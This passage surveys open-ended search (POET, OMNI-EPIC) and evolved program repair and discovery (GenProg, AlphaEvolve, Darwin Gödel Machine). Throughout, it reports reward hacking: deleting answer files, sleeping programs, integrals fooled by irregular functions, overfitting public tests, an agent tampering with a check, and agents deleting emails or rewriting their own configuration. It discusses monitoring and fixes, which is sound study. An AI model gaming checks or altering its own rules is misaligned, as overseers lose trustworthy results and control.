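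The program first makes new courses by mutation, which changes some of a parent course's numbers by a small step. Any course whose walker scores at least 200 can be a parent. The program then tests a copy of the parent course's walker on the new course. It discards the course if the walker scores below 50, which means the course is probably too hard to learn from, or above 300, which means it is too easy. Among the remaining courses, it gives priority to those least like earlier ones. POET also admits courses that no walker can finish yet, whereas a previous system by Jonathan Brant and Stanley, which evolved mazes and maze solvers, kept only mazes that a current solver could already complete.

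Each walker then trains on its own course with an evolution strategy that uses 512 noisy copies of the network in each step. Qiu and colleagues later used a strategy much like this one on language models.

Finally, the program tries transfers by testing walkers from other courses on each course, both as they are and after one training step there. If one beats the course's own walker, a copy of it replaces that walker. In these experiments, the program kept up to 20 courses active at once and removed the oldest to make room for new ones.

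### Learning to stand up

In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. This worked well enough that further training didn't change it. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of the flat course with small stumps and moved a copy of the crouching walker there. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

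At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the standing walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and kept improving. After 3,000 iterations of training, the standing gait scored 349 on flat ground and the crouching gait scored 309. A person training a robot only to cross flat ground would have had little reason to include stumps.

### Training directly on the hard courses

Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained walkers from scratch on each with the same evolution strategy. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the pass mark of 230. These walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle.

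The penalty for falling makes this a sensible choice in the short term. Suppose a walker has 15 points when it reaches a gap. If it stops, it keeps them, and if it jumps and falls, it ends with −85. Even if clearing the gap guaranteed a final score of 230, the walker would need to succeed in about 32 percent of its attempts for jumping to give a higher average score, which is unlikely early in training.

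A second control trained walkers on a hand-built sequence of courses, which started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step toward a target course, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. Wang and colleagues called a course extremely challenging if it met three conditions: its tallest stumps were at least 1.2 times as high as those in a standard benchmark, its widest gaps at least 2 times as wide, and its roughness at least 4.5 times as great. Very challenging courses met two of these conditions, and challenging ones met one. Walkers trained on the sequence often solved the challenging courses but did not match POET's on the two harder levels.

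These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. Woolley and Stanley's attempts to re-evolve Picbreeder's pictures had the same weakness. The second control also received only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors, while POET was also training walkers on many other courses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance, so it would be a risky choice for an engineer who needs a robot to cross one particular course.

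The test of transfers avoids the problem of choosing targets afterwards. When Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfers turned off, it solved no extremely challenging courses.

### Enhanced POET and a count of solved challenges

The original POET described each course with a list of numbers and measured the course's novelty by comparing its list with those of other courses. A person had to choose the numbers, and the list limited courses to a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network like those that drew Picbreeder's pictures. The network computes the ground height at each horizontal position and can produce more intricate landscapes as it grows.

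The new system measures a course's novelty by comparing how walkers rank on it with how they rank on other courses. It tests all current and archived walkers on the course, treats very low scores as equal and very high scores as equal, and converts the results to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. If three walkers rank (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground and in the same order on a gentle slope, the distance between the two courses is zero, however different they look. If the walkers rank in reverse order on a course with stumps, its distance from flat ground is √2, or about 1.41. The system then scores novelty as novelty search does, using the five nearest neighbours. On the original obstacles, this general measure needed about 82 percent more computation than the hand-designed one to reach the same results.

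Enhanced POET also made it harder for a walker from one course to replace the walker on another. The newcomer had to beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both before and after a training step. The chance of replacement fell from about 50 to 22 percent, while the system solved equally difficult courses with a fifth less computation. Many of the earlier replacements now appear to have resulted from lucky scores, although in 2019 the team had cited the high replacement rate as a sign of how often transfers helped.

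To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far and that the system later solved. Trivial or impossible courses therefore don't add to the count. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, as the supply of new obstacles ran out. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000, though more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. The researchers expected it to level off eventually too, since this walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground.

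### Novel and learnable

Counting solved courses works only for systems that produce challenges and solutions. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a more general definition, based on an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

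$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system meets two conditions. However long an observer has watched it, some later output will be harder to predict from what they have seen so far, and watching for longer improves their predictions. A television showing random static fails the first condition, because it never gets harder to predict once the observer has learned how the static is distributed. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

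Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended by this definition, but only until its walkers can handle every possible terrain. A language model trained once on a fixed collection of text isn't open-ended to an observer who can learn that collection.

One objection is that the definition leaves the observer to decide what is interesting. For example, a program could toss a coin at each step and move a marker one place left or right. After t steps, the best guess for the marker's position at a later step T is its current position, and the expected squared error is T − t. This error grows as T increases and shrinks as t increases, so the marker meets both conditions forever, although few people would call it inventive. Hughes and colleagues could reply that an observer who doesn't care where the marker is should measure error on something else. In their account, an observer expresses what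 is worth learning about by choosing the error measure. This makes the definition flexible, but it doesn't tell an engineer which measure to choose.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models could supply the missing judgement because they have learned what people find interesting or dull from a huge amount of writing. They tested this in a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring variants (such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of one) and 1,023 impossible tasks.

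A common way to choose training tasks is by learning progress, which favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. This avoids impossible tasks but can spend a lot of time on the variants. OMNI also asked GPT-3 which tasks would be interesting, given what the agent could already do, and cut the weight of the others to a thousandth:

| How the system chose tasks | Possible tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 |
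|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The agent learned more of the tasks even though it mostly practised the interesting ones. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and most of the difficulty was in spotting repetition. The experiment did not test the much harder problem of recognising which unfamiliar tasks will lead to further progress.

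*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the tasks. The model describes a new task, then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a check for success. In a second request, the model judges whether the task is interesting compared with the most similar ones in the archive. If it is, a simulated robot trains on it, usually starting from a controller that succeeded at a related task. In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and then a bridge with both. After it failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

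Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is less open to reward hacking than the reward, because the robot doesn't train on it. However, the check determines which controllers enter the archive and become starting points for later tasks, so it still exerts selection pressure. When 50 people judged the robots' attempts, their judgments matched the check's results 72.7 percent of the time. Many of those results were therefore doubtful, and a controller that passed by mistake could be copied into later tasks.

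The model that judges whether tasks are interesting can fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and expect any such model to show faults once a system optimises against it. For example, if they trained the task generator to score well with the model, it might learn to write descriptions that sound original while the tasks stay much the same. They suggest updating the model with new human ratings. That should correct the faults people notice, but training would then push the generator towards exploiting others.

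OMNI-EPIC puts less pressure on the judge than such training would, because it uses the judge only to accept or reject proposals. But its researchers also changed Enhanced POET's count of solved challenges to include a model's opinion of whether each task was interesting, which gives an advantage to a system that filters its tasks this way. OMNI-EPIC also did better in their other comparison, which measured how widely the task descriptions varied and didn't rely on a model's opinion. Earle and colleagues' 2026 version of Picbreeder suggests a risk in longer runs, because the AI models that chose the parents there let unreadable grey patterns spread.

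### Steering a search with no stated destination

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that these systems are harder to control because the designer influences the results so indirectly. It distinguishes what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents come to pursue. Krcah's reward for height was an attempt to describe a jump, but someone who hopes that an open-ended search will produce intelligence may reward only survival or novelty, on the theory that intelligence will eventually follow. The paper compares this designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and incentives but doesn't choose the products.

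Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether such steering works. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged other wildlife and left the pest unaffected. The researchers make few firm recommendations, but they propose experiments, such as copying a search partway through and letting the copies continue separately to see how far their results diverge.

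*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition by Hughes and colleagues to argue that safety checks go out of date. If later products keep getting harder to predict from what an observer knew at the time of a check, then a safe result is weak evidence about them. This is a good argument against testing a system once and then leaving it to run. It doesn't establish that the later products will be harmful, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment. The learnability half of the definition is also somewhat reassuring, because an observer who keeps watching should keep getting better at prediction. Sheth and colleagues therefore recommend continuous monitoring and limits on how much each product may differ from the last.

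Their examples from current AI agents vary in relevance. One agent condensed its working memory, lost an instruction to ask first, and began deleting a user's emails. This seems closer to an ordinary memory fault. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. That example is more relevant because the agent was altering the rules meant to guide it.

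The main objection to these proposals, which Ecoffet and colleagues raise themselves, is that they would restrict the openness that makes such systems valuable. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet people use the minds it produced to pursue love, justice and knowledge, sometimes instead of having children. If human motives had stayed strictly in line with that reward, most of what we value would be missing. On a smaller scale, a rule in POET that kept walkers close to their existing gaits might have prevented the croucher from ever standing up.

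Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to restrict all open-ended research, and that games and art can tolerate more freedom than medicine or robotics. They also suggest limiting what a system can do outside a sandbox while oversight methods improve. This seems the better compromise where possible, because it doesn't restrict the search. It worked for POET, whose walkers never left the simulator. It will be harder to maintain for a system that people run to use its inventions.

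## Programs evolved to pass tests, from GenProg to AlphaEvolve

OMNI-EPIC used a language model to write new tasks for a simulated robot. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write solutions, while a person supplies the task and the scoring code. GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and others introduced in 2009, had already evolved programs against tests without a language model. It used random edits to evolve repairs to faulty programs, and many of its repairs passed the tests without fixing the fault.

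### Repairs scored by tests

A programmer uses GenProg to repair a bug by giving it the faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg makes many copies of the program and deletes, inserts or replaces statements in them. It takes new statements from elsewhere in the same program, so its edits are more likely to run than the random changes to Fortran text that worried Holland. It then runs the tests on each copy, and the copies that pass more tests have more offspring.

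Lehman and colleagues, who include Weimer and Forrest, describe three exploits. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Holland's check for bad sorting programs has the same gap. Testing whether the output contains the same numbers as the input would close this gap.

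In another experiment, candidate programs scored higher the closer their output was to correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores even though they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code treated a missing file as a perfect match. This gave every other candidate full marks too, so the scores no longer distinguished better programs from worse ones.

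In a third project, the researchers limited each candidate program's processor time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour eventually led to real repairs in all three cases.

### How many repairs were correct

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs. Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard audited those patches in 2015, along with patches from two related systems, and judged that GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of the 105 bugs.

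Part of the gap came from faults in the code that ran the tests, which had accepted patches that failed them. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarises what the auditors found after correcting those faults. The systems still produced many more patches that passed the tests than correct ones, and most of the passing patches amounted to deleting functionality. For example, if a program crashes on a certain kind of file, deleting the code that handles such files stops the crash, and the patch passes unless a test opens a valid file of that kind.

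To show how little GenProg's search added, the auditors built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), by Long and Rinard, reports that some of the audited patches had harmful effects, including new security holes and memory leaks.

Program repair researchers now call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it does what the developers intended. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), they seldom measured correctness before 2015.

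The auditors wrote additional tests that exposed the bad patches. When GenProg was given these tests, it found no patches at all, according to *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020). Long and Rinard partly blamed search spaces that contained very few correct patches. Stricter tests can rule out bad repairs, but the search still fails if its mutations never produce a good one.

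Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, reached a similar diagnosis in a separate 2015 study with Edward Smith and others. They found that patches often broke functionality the tests covered poorly. They also found that more thorough tests led to better patches, which is more encouraging than the audit's experience with added tests. Later researchers tried to filter out incorrect patches instead. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) describes a method that compares how a program runs before and after a patch. On 139 patches from several systems, it rejected 56.3 percent of the incorrect ones and none of the correct ones.

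### How AlphaEvolve works

An AlphaEvolve user marks which parts of a program may change and supplies a first version, which can be crude as long as it runs. The user also writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, plus a few others as inspiration.
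2. Build a prompt that contains their code and scores, a description of the problem, and any advice or research papers the user has provided.
3. Ask a language model for changes. It usually replies with blocks of existing code to find and new code to put in their place.
4. Apply the changes and run the evaluation function, often with easy tests first so that poor candidates stop early.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

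The database borrows from MAP-Elites and from methods that keep several partly separate populations, so the system can build on programs that don't have the top score. The 2025 version used Google's faster Gemini 2.0 Flash for most suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

Holland looked for a code less easily broken by mutation, but AlphaEvolve's developers kept ordinary programming languages and used a language model to alter the programs. A language model can rewrite a whole algorithm and adjust every line that depends on it, whereas GenProg could only rearrange statements. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had already used a language model this way, but it evolved a single short function and needed millions of samples from the model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines with thousands of samples.

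For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer. The evaluator gives each program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. One slow request to a language model can thus produce a search through millions of candidates that each take little compute. Programs that make large improvements tend to score best early in the evolutionary run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do so later.

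Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution mattered by giving the model the original program each time instead of earlier successes. Results were clearly worse on both problems, matrix multiplication and sphere packing. Using only a small model also worsened results on matrix multiplication. Each result is an average of only three runs, but together they suggest that the model and the selection both contribute.

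### Records, and what has overtaken them

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Novikov and colleagues claim less than the common retelling that this was the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they could not be used recursively on larger matrices. A recursive method with 47 also existed for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1.

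Recursion matters because a large matrix can be split into 16 blocks and multiplied as if each block were a number. If the 4 by 4 method takes R multiplications, the total for an n by n matrix grows roughly as n to the power log₄R:

$$\log_4 49 \approx 2.807 \qquad \log_4 48 \approx 2.792$$

Mathematicians already knew methods with an exponent of about 2.37, but these are useless for matrices of practical size. AlphaEvolve's record was therefore for small matrices. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

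Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

AlphaEvolve produced some of its most valuable results inside Google. An evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. Engineers tested the rule on workloads the search had not seen, then confirmed the gain after deployment. Another evolved rule made an important matrix operation 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also changed a chip's arithmetic circuit, but a later design tool found the same change independently.

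Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It also reports that AlphaEvolve increased how often a neural network found a workable solution to an electricity-grid problem, from 14 percent of cases to over 88 percent.

AlphaEvolve finds examples and scores them, so it could lower the number of multiplications but could not prove that no better method exists. Newer systems have moved beyond this kind of search. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's Aletheia produced several papers with minimal human help.

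### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give a fuller picture of what AlphaEvolve can and can't do. The team, which includes the mathematician Terence Tao, tried 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. These examples show the range:

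| Problem | Benchmark | AlphaEvolve's result |
|---|---|---|
| Small sets of whole numbers whose differences cover 1 to n (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390, after the team supplied code for a known construction |
| How closely one function's products with shifted copies of itself can resemble a flat block (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962, later 0.961 |
| A constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675, proved to be the limit | 1.5080, or about 1.533 with hints |
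| A lower bound on how common primes are, with the problem's identity hidden | 0.9926 | 0.938 |
| Counterexamples to conjectures of Sendov, Crouzeix and Sidorenko | None known | None found |

Boyer and Li soon beat AlphaEvolve's first result in the second row, reaching 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it also found gradient-based methods and beat Boyer and Li's result.

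The finite-field Kakeya problem is to find the smallest set of points, in a space with finitely many points, that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions that slightly improved on the best known one. Deep Think, another Google system, worked out the construction's exact size and a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so mathematicians checked it by hand.

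A surprising result from AlphaEvolve led researchers to discover a mistake in their conjecture. They believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, but it found none for some of them. The researchers then realised that they had overlooked a consequence of their condition that a polynomial's roots add up to zero. One of their limiting cases needed all the roots to be real and equally far from zero, and an odd number of such roots can't add up to zero. For example, 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1. The researchers revised their conjecture, and another mathematician later proved it.

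Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference is probably due to the kinds of problems. A mathematician can often write down exactly what counts as a better sphere packing, while a scientist in another field may learn what the score left out only after seeing a bad result.

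### A function that fooled the integral

The mathematicians saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in several experiments. The clearest case was the first problem they tried. It asks for a function f that is never negative and makes this score as large as possible:

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{\displaystyle\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\displaystyle\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}$$

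The numerator is the smallest overlap between f and a copy of itself shifted by t, for t between 0 and 1. The denominator is the square of the area under f, so a function can't score higher just by being larger. Mathematicians had already found a function that scored about 0.37 and proved that none could score above 0.411.

Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

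As a simplified example, suppose f equals 1 on an interval of length 2 and 0 elsewhere. Its area is 2 and its smallest overlap is 1, at a shift of 1, so its true score is 1/2², or 1/4. A computer estimates the area by checking the function's height at a finite number of points. If f drops to zero in very thin gaps at half of the points used for the bottom integral, the computer estimates the area as 1 instead of 2. If the top integral uses different points that miss the gaps, the estimated score is 1/1², or 1, four times the true value. A finer grid would help only until the search found narrower gaps.

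The repair that Georgiev and colleagues propose is to allow only step functions, which stay constant on intervals of a fixed width h. If the heights of the steps are a₁, a₂ and so on, and a whole number of steps fits into a length of 1, the score becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\displaystyle\min_{0 \le k \le 1/h} \sum_i a_i\,a_{i+k}}{h\left(\displaystyle\sum_i a_i\right)^2}$$

The overlap of two such functions changes linearly as the shift moves between consecutive multiples of h, so its minimum must occur at a multiple of h. Checking only those shifts therefore gives the exact minimum, apart from rounding error, and leaves no gaps between sample points for a candidate to exploit. With h = 0.5 and four steps of height 1, the formula gives 2/(0.5 × 16) = 1/4, which is correct.

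This restriction loses little generality, because step functions with narrow enough steps can approximate the others as closely as needed. The mathematicians did not rerun the problem, but the same approach improved the known bounds on several closely related problems.

Other verifiers were also too lenient. Some checked only at selected points that a function was positive, so it could be negative in between. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast but "leaky" verifier that used ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. Novikov and colleagues avoided such errors in matrix multiplication by rounding every entry to a whole or half number before checking the result, so a method that was only approximately right earned no credit.

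### Google's advice to users

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns AlphaEvolve users about three problems. If the score adds up several measures, the search may raise the easiest one and ignore the rest. If breaking a constraint only lowers the score, the search may break it to gain more points elsewhere. Candidate programs may also exploit the evaluator through rounding errors or leaked test data.

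The second problem is that the penalty can be too small. Suppose the best legal delivery schedule scores 100, while one that overloads the trucks by 10 tonnes scores 150 before penalties. With a penalty of 1 point per tonne, the illegal schedule still scores higher, 140 to 100. The legal schedule scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 5 points per tonne, and the user may not know that number in advance. Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, a sentence in the problem description saying that such solutions are invalid whatever they score.

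However, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends turning even hard constraints into penalties, so that a candidate that nearly satisfies a constraint scores better than one that badly violates it. It also suggests giving 0.8 to a program that passes four of five tests. But partial credit also rewards candidates that the user would reject, the same trade-off Layzell faced when he rewarded noise.

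Google Cloud also suggests banning code that can access the operating system, comparing the protected parts of a program with the original, and putting the scoring code in a file the language model can't see. The ban would have stopped many attempts to delete answer files. Another check is to flag programs that finish in microseconds, since they may just print a memorised answer, though this would not have caught the GenProg programs that slept.

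Google Cloud advises using fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable. But they also give every candidate the same test, and Ofria's digital organisms evolved to recognise fixed test inputs. Google Cloud also recommends a final check on held-out data, which the search has never used. This should catch a winner that works only on the fixed cases, although by then the search may have used all its allotted computation on it.

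### What the searches change

A score can rise because the search has found something new or because it has only adjusted a few numbers. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied this with EvoTrace, a collection of 121 complete runs. The runs covered four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, five language models and 16 tasks, of which six were mathematical and ten came from programming contests in which entries compete for the best score. Each run had 100 rounds, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs.

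The researchers had a language model sort every edit into nine types and checked a sample against human labels. The most common type was changing numerical settings. Edits that added an outside software library, made the code more efficient or changed its overall structure were less common but more likely to raise the score.

In a typical run, about 30 percent of the added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. These lines usually returned only about five rounds after they were deleted, which looks more like repeating the same edits than correcting mistaken deletions.

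Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned only the numbers in them, using a standard optimiser that could test 24 settings. This improved 22 of them. Of the 15 tuned programs they could compare with the best program from the full evolutionary run, 13 did as well or better. On one problem about placing points in a triangle, the full run had reached 0.521, and tuning an earlier program from that run gave 0.886.

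The result rests on only fifteen comparisons, and the tuned programs already contained whatever structure evolution had found by then. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that the later rounds of such runs discovered much. Users could save a lot of computing by having the language model look for new structures and a conventional optimiser tune the numbers.

The researchers also replayed the requests that had led to 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically earned about 76 percent of the original score. Breakthroughs therefore seem to depend more on the context the search had built up than on one lucky reply.

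### Gains that did not carry over

On the contest problems, each run received its score on the public cases but not on the private ones that decide the official result. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the private cases and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

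*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, measures this on a larger scale. Its researchers gave three leading models, in five different set-ups, a public set of tests to improve against and kept a more realistic set hidden. They then counted how often a program improved on the public tests without improving on the hidden ones:

| | Share with public gains only |
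|---|---|
| Code for graphics processors (KernelBench) | 73.8% |
| Contest problems (ALE-Bench) | 46.8% |
| After 10 steps of optimisation | 26.4% |
| After 100 steps | 57.8% |

The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, a term it applies to more than exploits like GenProg's empty list. A program that happens to fit the public test cases would also count, even if nothing in its code looks like a trick.

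Some of the growth between 10 and 100 steps should occur even without tricks. Suppose every candidate is equally good and the public tests add random error to its score. The best of 10 candidates will then score about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5, so luck inflates the winning score more as the search compares more candidates. Whether the growth comes from tricks or luck, the user doesn't get a better program.

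The researchers also tried having the model criticise its own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in score. This cut the rate by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench set-ups, but on ALE-Bench it gave no consistent benefit and sometimes made things worse. Self-criticism may catch an obvious shortcut, but a model that sees only the public tests cannot directly tell whether an improvement that looks legitimate will carry over to other tests.

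### Agents that rewrite themselves

In AlphaEvolve's usual experiments, the evolving program and the system that edits it are separate. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined them, so the system edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would change its code only after proving the change was beneficial. Such proofs are not practical for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change on coding problems instead.

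The search began with one coding agent, a program that let a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version went into the archive if it still ran and could edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. As in MAP-Elites, a low-scoring agent could therefore have higher-scoring descendants.

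After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20.0 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements included better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs. Scores rose less when the original agent made all the changes, or when the system always built on the latest version instead of using the archive.

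The system is only partly self-improving. Its agents rewrote the software around a language model, but the model and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed. Newer models score well above 50 percent on SWE-bench with simple tools, so the gain over the starting agent is now more informative than the final score. Zhang and colleagues also found that an agent could raise its score by tampering with a check instead of fixing the fault that the check was meant to detect.

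Later systems change how the search picks parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. This addresses a weakness in the original idea, since an agent that solves coding problems well isn't necessarily the best at producing better agents.

### Mutations from a model that has read about the problem

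GenProg's mutations used no information about what a program was for. A language model's training data may include the textbook solution, earlier failed attempts and papers on closely related problems. This makes the search faster but its discoveries harder to assess.

In several of Georgiev and colleagues' tests, AlphaEvolve gave the right answer almost at once. When they asked it to find the extremal function for the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result, it proposed the correct bell curve within two iterations. They took this as a sign that the model had recognised the problem. When they disguised a question about primes, it still picked out the Möbius function, a standard tool of number theory, but its score fell short of a nineteenth-century bound. On the Hardy–Littlewood problem, the model did not seem to connect the formula with the published work, and it did not reach the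 known answer even with hints.

These cases suggest that some of AlphaEvolve's strength on famous problems comes from recall. Recall can't explain a construction better than any published one, but the new idea may be close to something in the model's training data. The mathematicians found that their four-dimensional Kakeya construction was close to one in the literature, although they had not given AlphaEvolve that paper. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were within reach but that nobody had taken the time to find.

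A small hint could also change what the search found. On one problem about points and lines, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the team told it that a much better size was possible, without explaining how. It then improved immediately and eventually matched that size. Random mutation could not have used such a hint. Likewise, Google Cloud's suggestion to state in words that some solutions are invalid would have made no difference to Krcah's towers.

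A model's knowledge can also narrow a search. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones occasionally, perhaps because the weaker models suggested more varied ideas.

The output of these systems is also easier to inspect. Thompson and Layzell spent months analysing one small circuit and still could not explain all of it. Google's evolved scheduling rule is a few lines of readable code, and Novikov and colleagues say this was one reason the company preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Some evolved search programs are long and obscure, but a person can often check the object a program finds without understanding how the program found it.

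The same knowledge may make exploits easier to find. A model can read the scoring code and reason about it, whereas a random search finds loopholes only by chance. Georgiev and colleagues asked for the longest stable overhang of a stack of blocks, using scoring code that allowed a small tolerance for rounding errors. AlphaEvolve produced the correct general formula, then subtracted exactly twice the tolerance from every position so that the stack would pass. This was harmless and kept the answer on the safe side of the limit. But a model that can do this calculation could also work out how far a candidate can break a rule before the check rejects it. Hiding the scoring code makes that harder, but also withholds details that the model could use to write a valid solution.

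## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases so far by where, if anywhere, the score and the goal came apart:

| Case | Goal | What earned a score | What evolved | Where the gap lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers | Walking | Average ground speed over ten seconds | Tall bodies that fell over | Fitness function |
| Sims's swimmers | Swimming | Speed | Twitching creatures that gained free energy | Simulator |
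| Krcah's jumpers | Jumping | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Motionless towers | Fitness function |
| Lipson and Pollack's pusher | Moving across a floor | Simulated distance | A robot that covered 27% of that distance | Simulator |
| Thompson's discriminator | Telling two tones apart | Difference in average output voltage | A clockless circuit that made errors when heated or cooled | None for his experiment; physical surroundings for a product |
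| Layzell's radios | Generating 25 kHz | Amplitude, and frequency over 2 milliseconds | Amplifiers of signals from nearby PCs | Fitness function and physical surroundings |
| ST5 antenna | Meeting NASA's requirements | Simulated gain and VSWR | A bent wire that flew in space | None |
| Tierra's parasites | Open-ended evolution | Nothing | Programs that ran their neighbours' copying code | None |
| EQU in Avida | A complex function built from simpler ones | Nine logic functions | EQU, in 23 of 50 populations | None |
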